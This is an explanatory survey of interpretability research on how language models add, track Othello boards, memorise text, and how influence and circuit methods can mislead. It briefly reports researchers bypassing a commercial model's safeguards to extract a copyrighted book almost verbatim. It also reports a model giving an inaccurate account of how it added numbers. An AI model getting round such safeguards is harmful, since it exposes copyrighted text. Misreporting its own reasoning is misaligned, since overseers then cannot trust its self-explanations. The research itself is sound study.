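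The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. That year is the volume number, which ends in 6, plus the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. So the model can apply a stored entry to a problem it must first recognise as addition. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not the method in the graph.

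### Whether the accounts conflict

To a large extent, the accounts describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that applies a threshold on one of the helix's circles behaves like a narrow rule. Suppose a neuron responds only when the cosine of the angle between the sum and 95 is above 0.9. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.81, so the neuron responds only to sums that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, the same threshold makes it respond to sums from 88 to 102, and from 188 up. The helix can therefore produce both the remainder rules and the range rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

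Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe their own features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the helix method. They also found features for sums that begin with particular digits. These features have no simple description in terms of waves, so the helix account is probably incomplete.

The accounts differ on how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. The clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines by a formula that holds for every pair, whereas the last-digit path in Claude has separate entries for different pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in GPT-J, and Claude is a different model. The two studies of GPT-J are also hard to compare. In one, it answered 80.5 per cent of sums correctly with numbers below 100 and an instruction to output only a number. In the other, it answered 23 per cent correctly with numbers up to 300 and no instruction.

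A fairer comparison would fit both descriptions to the same neurons on some of the sums, then replace the neurons' activations on the remaining sums with each description's predictions and check which better reproduces the model's answers, including its mistakes. One could also replace the model's representation of 36 in 36 + 59 with a point on the helix halfway between 36 and 37. A formula for rotation would map it to a point halfway between 95 and 96, but a table of digit pairs has no entry for it.

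*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds evidence for a general procedure. It reports that a single module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B handles ordinary sums as well as questions about days and months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Separate groups of neurons compute the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10, and their activation patterns look similar across tasks. The researchers made the model name a different month by changing the module's output, but they had to enlarge the circles in that output to many times their natural size. They call their account incomplete.

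*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether sums written as symbols, text and code use the same neurons. It notes that removing arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic but has comparatively little effect on many other abilities.

### Longer numbers

The models in all the studies above read each number as a single token, so these studies don't show how a model carries from one token to the next. Even among single-token numbers, GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different part of its vector space from two-digit ones, so the helix for numbers below 100 doesn't simply continue. Google's Gemma 2 9B splits every number into digits, so it must have some further method for combining them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis might give different results for such a model.

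Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers digit by digit. The model split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit position, and used different algorithms for different positions. It did badly on one rare kind of sum, where a carry has to pass through several positions in a row. In 44,445 + 55,555, for example, the carry from the last digits changes all the other digits of the answer. A one-layer model has little opportunity to pass a carry along step by step.

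### A board that the model never saw

The board game Othello allows a clearer test of whether a model tracks something beyond its input. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

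In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. They didn't give it the rules or any picture of a board. The model predicts legal moves almost perfectly. Beckmann and Queloz ask whether it does this from superficial statistics of the move lists or by keeping track of the board.

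Probes recovered the state of every square from the model's internal vectors. When Li and colleagues edited those vectors to flip a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one. The edit matters because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, these probes were non-linear and might have computed the board themselves.

A second group, led by Neel Nanda, removed most of that doubt in the same year. They found that a linear probe can read the board if it labels discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, instead of black or white. Editing along these directions changed the predicted moves in the same way. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeated such edits with near-perfect success. The earlier probes needed to be non-linear because the researchers had chosen the wrong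 labels, much as the choice of Fourier transform had hidden the structure of modular multiplication.

The result holds across different networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that a separate probe for each square misses part of the representation's structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts.

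### Local rules for updating the board

A model may represent the board well without using a general rule to compute it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, concludes that the model uses many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron activates when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The same pattern one row down does not activate it, so the model needs another neuron for that row.

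The four researchers can't rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm, but their best guess is that it has only the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to search automatically for neurons that follow such rules. It describes the model's overall procedure as two steps, updating the board and then choosing the legal moves.

A commenter on the 2024 post argues that a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Othello-GPT has to fit the whole board into the vector at each move, so it can't simply apply the same weights to every square in turn. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a transformer that treats each square as a token, which lets it reuse weights across the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela represents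 good future moves and depends on them for its choice in some positions. Leela is not a language model and is trained to win, so comparing it with Othello-GPT doesn't isolate the effect of giving each square its own token. But its use of future moves does show that a network trained on a board game can learn more than rules about the current position.

Another commenter suggests looking for grokking, since longer training might replace the collection of special cases with something more compact. Varma's theory would predict this only if the network could represent the compact solution and that solution produced equally large logits from smaller weights.

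### Good prediction without a coherent world model

Keyon Vafa and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model has learned a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets and forced detours, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

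*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, called an inductive bias probe. The researchers give a trained model a small new task in which the answer depends only on the underlying state, such as the Othello board. A model that organises its knowledge around that state should treat move lists that lead to the same board alike and distinguish lists that lead to different boards. Models that predicted moves very well often failed this test, and tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. A model fine-tuned to output the board sometimes got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

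A transformer trained on the orbits of planets showed the same gap. It predicted future positions accurately, but after fine-tuning to predict the force on a planet, it gave answers that did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best fit those answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This result is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT's board. Those edits show that the model uses a board-like representation to choose moves, while the later test measures whether the model relies on it to learn something new. Othello-GPT has access to the whole list of moves at every turn, so it never has to keep a complete board that would serve other purposes. A poor result could also mean that the model has the board but that fine-tuning, which changes the weights, did not make use of it.

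### How partial rules fail

The mechanisms in this section fall between a lookup table and a complete algorithm. The neuron for A4 works in any game where its pattern occurs, including games nobody has played, and the entry for 6 plus 9 works in both sums and journal citations. A model can therefore be highly accurate on new inputs without using a general rule for addition or Othello.

Such a method should fail where its rules are missing, too weak or too imprecise, so its errors should follow a pattern. GPT-J's errors of exactly ten fit this description, as do the one-layer model's failures on long carries. Random testing can easily miss such failures. A carry passes through a position when the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. A carry from the last digit therefore passes through the next three positions in only about one sum in 2,200, so a random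 test of 1,000 sums would probably contain no such case.

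## Memorised text: where it sits in the weights and which training data drive an answer

It is hard to tell from a correct sum whether a model applied a rule or recalled the answer. Verbatim memorisation is easier to test when the training text is public.

### How extraction tests work

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it follows some $k$-token prefix in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly when given that prefix. The model always outputs its most probable next token, so its output isn't random. They tested the GPT-Neo family, whose largest member is GPT-J, on sequences from its training data, an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. For each sequence, they held back the last 50 tokens, about 25 words, and prompted the model with the rest.

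The share of extractable sequences rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. With GPT-J, 33 per cent of sequences were extractable from a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent from a 450-token prompt. The sample deliberately contained many repeated sequences, so these percentages describe trends rather than the overall rate of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues estimate that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole Pile.

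Each extra copy of a passage in the training data pushes the weights towards the same continuation again, and a longer prompt helps to distinguish the passage from others that begin similarly. Small gains in accuracy per token also greatly raise the success rate, because a single wrong token fails the test. If each token independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the model completes all 50 only 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per token, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time.

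To check whether better models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 XL completed about 6 per cent of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced therefore came from having seen the text.

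Later measurements mostly show the same trends. In *Shared Path* (2025), a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters exactly reproduced 0.32 per cent of the test passages, and the 13-billion-parameter version reproduced 1.56 per cent. But in another family, mT5, the largest model tested memorised less than a smaller one.

Models also memorise some texts far more than others, which averages hide. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most books. But for 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book, it would reproduce a 50-token excerpt at least half the time. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models a short opening and then repeatedly asked them to continue. After the researchers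 bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96 per cent of the same book nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent. A short prompt is enough in such cases because the text the model has already produced serves as a prompt for the rest.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

An extraction test can overcount or undercount memorised text. A model that can add will complete a sum from its training data even if it has not memorised that sum. Conversely, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models from which they could extract nothing, but they could still tell quite reliably from the loss on a text whether it had been in the training data.

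They therefore measure memorisation by compression. A model that gives a text probability $p$ can encode it in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a text it knows well takes few bits. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents what anyone could predict about such text:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) \approx \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\ p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

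If the reference model needs 40 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 10, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. The trained model has memorised nothing if both need 10 bits, even if it can recite the sentence.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small GPT-style transformers on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As they enlarged the dataset, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

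At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. If a reference model needs 3 bits for each token of ordinary text, that capacity would cover 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.12 per cent of a trillion-token training set, with no room left for grammar or any other skill. A model can recite a larger share if the data contain many duplicates, because it has to store a repeated passage only once.

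This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiments had about 20 million parameters. It has some support from a formula that uses the same capacity to predict how well a test can tell training texts from other texts. For models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on datasets of three sizes, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 (0.5 is guessing), and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The formula also implies that for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current ones are, the test can't detect an average training text, though this doesn't apply to passages with many copies in the training data.

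The figure of 3.6 also depends on what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's procedure with random labels and measured only 0.78. All such measurements are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

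### Whether memorising comes first

Morris and colleagues found that when models were trained on real text, their performance on new text got worse as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity and improved once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, and so begins to generalise.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, report the opposite order. Their artificial language has 60 words in six categories, and each sentence contains one word from every category, in one of two permitted word orders. A model with no knowledge of the language needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence, while one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. A model can use fewer bits only by memorising particular sentences.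 Early in training, the number of bits needed for familiar and new sentences fell together towards 20.9. Later, in the two larger models, it fell below 20.9 for familiar sentences and rose for new ones. The smallest model stayed close to the grammar throughout.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues compare models trained for a long time on datasets of different sizes, while the second study follows single runs on one dataset. A model may well learn the grammar first and then memorise the sentences if training continues on a small enough dataset. But the second study is evidence against the idea that a model has to fill its memory before it can generalise at all.

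### Looking for the location of a passage

If a memorised passage had its own place in the weights, researchers could find and delete it. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, using the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. From 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each, they selected 442 whose second half the model reproduced exactly. They compared these with paragraphs where the model got at most the first ten tokens of the second half right.

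They first replaced single tokens in the prompt with random ones. In one example, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, changed 45 of the 50 tokens that the model had recited. After such replacements, the model usually still wrote sensible text. The tokens with such large effects tended to be distinctive words, although memorised paragraphs were on average harder to disrupt than non-memorised ones.

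Stoehr and colleagues then computed gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the loss on a paragraph. Memorised paragraphs had more of their gradient in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. One attention head in layer 1 stood out because it attended mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe" in a subscription notice. The head plausibly gathers the words that identify a passage, and these act as a key much as a subject's name does for a stored fact.

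Next, they tried to make the model forget the paragraphs by training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients. This erased more memorised text than training all the weights, and did less damage to other text. Training a random 0.1 per cent had little effect. This shows that the chosen weights are a good place to intervene, but as Hase and colleagues found for facts, that need not be where the model stores the text. Activation patching in the same model pointed to other components.

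Memorised text is hard to delete partly because reciting it also uses the model's ordinary ability to write. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models on data with chosen passages inserted. Models from later checkpoints, which were better at language, memorised new passages more readily. As *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises their findings, vectors in the lower layers encode some of the important tokens still to come, and the model fills the gaps between them by ordinary prediction. Removing every trace of a passage would therefore also damage the model's language skills, while a method that spares those skills may leave enough information for the model to reconstruct the text.

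Other studies point to different layers. *Guess or Recall?* cites work by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), who reduced verbatim memorisation by switching off attention in the highest layers, with little loss of performance. *Guess or Recall?* suggests that findings conflict because researchers group together different kinds of memorisation, such as text that a model recalls and text that it could have guessed. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), Verna Dankers and Ivan Titov trained models on 12 text-classification tasks in which some examples had wrong labels. The models built up the memorised labels gradually over many layers, and the layers that contributed most differed from task to task.

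### Sorting weights by how many texts depend on them

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for what memorised passages have in common instead of locating each one in the weights. They use curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorised text, the curvature is high in some directions because a small change to the weights along them disrupts the recitation. These directions look flat when the curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second direction ranks below the first even though it matters far more to that one text.

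It would be impossible to compute the full table of curvatures for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be its input and $g$ the gradient of the loss at its output. They average over about 20 million tokens of text to get

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

and then split the weights into components:

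$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is large if inputs often point in that direction. The vector $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is large if the loss is sensitive to outputs in that direction. The weight $C_{ij}$ connects the two directions. A component gets a high score only if the model uses it often and the loss is sensitive to its output. The researchers keep the highest-scoring components that together account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

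They first tested the idea on an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on 10 per cent of the pictures. The edit reduced the share of those pictures given their random label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned a rule that also worked for the mislabelled pictures and memorised their random labels in addition, much as in the rules-and-facts model.

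They then edited MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model reproduced exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent. After another method, which trains the model on examples of text to forget, the model still reproduced 6.0 per cent of the training passages and 60.0 per cent of the quotations.

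The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and maths problems | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model's accuracy on factual questions clearly depended on whether the answer was in the prompt. The model retained common facts best. It lost hardly any accuracy on countries' largest cities but 78 per cent of its accuracy on the chief executives of companies. On a maths problem about flocks of sheep, it wrote the same steps as before the edit, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

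The model may not have memorised its arithmetic. The method ranks components by how widely the model uses them, so a general procedure for addition would also rank low if few of the sampled texts contained sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the lost components could belong to a precise mechanism like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The results fit both that account and the one based on narrow rules. They are better evidence about logical reasoning, which evidently does not depend on the components needed for recitation.

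The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which ignores curvature and discards the smallest singular values of one layer's matrices, removed about as much recitation from the 7B model but worked less well on a smaller one. When the researchers shifted the prompt's position in the text, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They expect that further training could bring more of the text back.

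### Changing what gets memorised during training

Developers can also limit memorisation before training, most commonly by removing duplicates from the training data. Gan and colleagues cite experiments in which models retrained on deduplicated text were much less vulnerable to attacks that extract private data. Carlini and colleagues caution that some passages with only a few copies remained extractable, so deduplication does not eliminate the problem.

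In *Memorization Sinks* (unrelated to attention sinks), Gaurav Ghosal, Pratyush Maini and Aditi Raghunathan (2025) propose storing memorised text in separate neurons from the start of training. They divide the neurons of each MLP layer into a shared group, which is always active, and a reserve. Each training document has its own small subset of the reserve, which is active whenever the model trains on that document. What the model learns from many documents collects in the shared neurons, while details of one document tend to collect in its subset, where training on other documents seldom overwrites them. Switching off the reserve after training removes much of the recitation and leaves general abilities largely intact.

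This method avoids the entanglement between memorised text and general language ability that Huang, Yang and Potts found in ordinary models. It tests whether the two can be separated by training a model to keep them apart. It can't help with a model that has already been trained. It also has to recognise copies of the same document, which is harder when they differ slightly.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues trained models on text that contained people's email addresses. When they removed the addresses a model had memorised and retrained it, it memorised others that it hadn't before. Adding more people's addresses could also make existing ones easier to extract. Memorisation in Feldman's sense depends on both the example and the rest of the training set, so there is no fixed list of memorised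 items to delete.

### Matching an answer to training text

The most direct way to find which training documents a model's answer came from is to search for shared wording. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in several trillion tokens of training text, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays the documents that contain them.

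A match shows that the model could have copied the words, but not that it did, since it might have written a common phrase without training on that document. The search also misses documents that the model learned from but that share no wording with its answer. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model translates a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The training text with the most estimated influence was a bilingual article about a pop singer's career, which shows how to translate but has no wording in common with the answer.

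### Estimating influence with gradients

To find such documents, researchers estimate how training on each one changed the answer. TracIn, one of the simpler methods, starts from a single training step. If the model trains on document $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on a test answer falls by approximately

$$\eta\, \nabla L(\text{answer}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

Suppose a model has just two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, and a gradient of (2, 1) for the answer. A document with gradient (1, 3) has a dot product of 5 with the answer's gradient, so training on that document lowers the loss on the answer by 0.05. A document with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1, so training on it raises the loss by 0.01. TracIn adds up these changes in loss over a series of checkpoints.

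Influence functions need only the finished model. They estimate what would happen to a measurement $M$ of the answer, such as its loss, if one gave document $z$ slightly more weight:

$$I(z) = -\nabla M^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The inverse of $H$ accounts for how much each change in the weights would worsen the model's other predictions. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $H$ would have about 280 trillion entries. The K-FAC approximation that Merullo and colleagues use replaces $H$ with two matrices that have 34 million entries in total, and refinements of this approximation have made the method feasible for models with billions of parameters.

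*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on answers from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Some questions were factual, and others required short mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do that kind of problem, in formulas, worked examples or code. A document that influenced the answer to one question about slopes usually influenced the answers to others with different numbers, whereas the answers to different factual questions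 were influenced by mostly different documents.

Documents containing the answers to the reasoning questions did not rank highly, though we would expect them to if the models had stored those answers. This is good evidence that the models learned a procedure from many examples, at least for these simple tasks. It is not conclusive, because 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data and the answers could have been elsewhere. Gan and colleagues describe another study with a similar result. It found the strongest signs of memorisation in factual question answering, and more novel output in translation and reasoning.

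### What an influence score leaves out

Barez and colleagues explain that an influence score in a large model describes a small adjustment to the finished model, one that keeps its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. The score doesn't show what the model would have said if it had never seen the document. Removing a document before training could have larger effects, as the experiments with email addresses show.

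Retraining the model without a document would measure those effects, but doing this for every document takes far too much computation. Researchers can approximate the effects with less computation by training several models on random parts of the data and fitting a simple formula to the differences. Even exact retraining would not give a single answer, since two runs on the same data can differ. Some newer methods therefore estimate how a document changes the range of likely outputs across runs. Barez and colleagues add that errors in the approximations accumulate during training, and that memory and computation are still an obstacle for the largest models.

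### When the training data are secret

None of these methods works without access to the training data. Someone without it can instead change a question slightly and treat a collapse in performance as a sign of memorisation, as in the tests with renamed block-stacking problems. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied this test to eight open code-writing models on 19 sets of benchmark problems. They altered each prompt by increasing amounts, all too small to change how a person would answer, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one level of alteration to the next.

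StarCoder had drops of up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that its developers included in its training data. QwenCoder's drops stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data, produced unexpectedly small drops. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalise on these two benchmarks.

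That conclusion is less certain than the one about StarCoder. A model that does badly on every version of a problem will also show only a small drop, and a model trained on many variants of a problem may have memorised it in a form that still works after small changes. Djiré and colleagues point out that large drops are ambiguous too, because a model that has only partly learned to solve a type of problem may also fail when the wording changes.

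## Tests of the methods: when a wrong explanation passes

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary trained model reaches its answers, so a wrong explanation that passes the usual tests may go unnoticed. Some researchers have therefore tried the methods on networks that run a known algorithm, and on networks that have learned nothing.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

In 2023, David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One such program reverses a sequence by counting the tokens, finding the position opposite each one (in a sequence of four, position 1 pairs with position 4), and copying the token from there. Researchers can run a circuit search on the compiled model and compare the result with the program. Miller and colleagues tested three search methods on tiny transformers compiled this way.

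Compiled weights differ from trained ones, though. Most are zero, and each variable in the program has its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. For *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained transformers to follow a known program. During training, they swapped one component's internal value between two inputs and penalised the model unless its output changed exactly as the program's would. They also penalised any effect from swapping components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary model's, and one of the trained circuits is a simplified version of the "Mary and John" circuit.

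On these models, a search that removes connections one at a time did well, and a much faster approximation based on gradients did almost as well. But the training procedure keeps everything outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so these models can't have backup heads like those in GPT-2. Success on such a benchmark is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, and gives only limited assurance that it works on trained language models.

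### Two circuits for the same answers

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Dozens of circuits in one network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have hundreds of valid interpretations.

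An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, which compute the four middle columns:

| $a$ | $b$ | Either | Both | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network adds half of (either − both) to half of (only $a$ + only $b$), and answers "true" if the total is above 0.25. Setting the "only $a$" and "only $b$" neurons to zero leaves every answer correct, so one researcher might report that the network checks that at least one input is true and rules out the case where both are. Setting the "either" and "both" neurons to zero instead also leaves every answer correct, so a second researcher might report that the network stores a small lookup table of the two cases where the answer is "true".

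Wang's completeness test would expose the problem here, because removing either pair from the full network does no damage. Méloux and colleagues found further ambiguity when they started instead with a candidate algorithm and searched for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values. Several incompatible algorithms fitted the same network.

Some researchers question whether a unique explanation is necessary, since several may be equally useful for predicting and controlling a network. Accepting several seems reasonable for the clock and pizza algorithms, which are both general rules, but less satisfactory when one candidate is a rule and the other a lookup table. XOR has only four possible inputs, so no held-out case can distinguish the two. Larger tasks have more inputs on which candidate explanations might disagree, but researchers have to look for those inputs.

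### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Patching can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. The risk is greatest when researchers replace only the part of a vector that lies along one direction, which they often find by searching for the direction with the largest effect. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda (2023) explain the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that simply outputs its input $x$. It has three hidden neurons:

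$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Only the third neuron carries $x$ to the output. The first also contains $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch completely changes the answer without changing the third neuron, which normally carries it. This happens because the first neuron differs between the two runs and the second has a connection to the output that the network does not otherwise use.

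Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small. In the task with Mary and John, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to control which name the model predicted, although patching the whole layer had little effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part that cannot affect the layer's output. They also link the illusion to fact editing, where an edit can work by activating a normally unused direction. This would help to explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts at layers where tracing showed little effect.

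In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would accept, because a feature spread over many neurons will often lie partly in directions that the next layer ignores. They attribute the GPT-2 examples largely to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about which cases to call illusions, but the three-neuron network shows that a successful patch along a chosen direction doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction.

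### Readable features in a random network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other texts. Features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

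Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in a random network, because text is already highly structured and the network preserves some of that structure. If the network maps the token "Subscribe" to a random direction, a sparse autoencoder can still find that direction, and the description "the word Subscribe" will be accurate. The features in trained models tended to be more abstract, but the interpretability score barely reflected this difference.

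A readable feature is weak evidence that the model has learned anything unless a network with random weights lacks similar features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude has better support, because changing it changed what the model wrote.

### A rule that looks like a stored example

The transcoders behind attribution graphs can make an error that bears directly on whether a model memorises. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, considers a network that computes the absolute value of each entry in a vector:

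$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The network applies the same rule to every input and stores no examples. On varied data, a transcoder trained to imitate it learned almost exactly this rule. Olah then added one repeated input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, to the transcoder's training data. When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised $p$ and produced the stored answer:

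$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the input $p$ gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature activates at 1 and outputs $p$, the right answer. The general rule would need three active features for the same input, so storing the answer incurs a smaller penalty. How strongly such features formed depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

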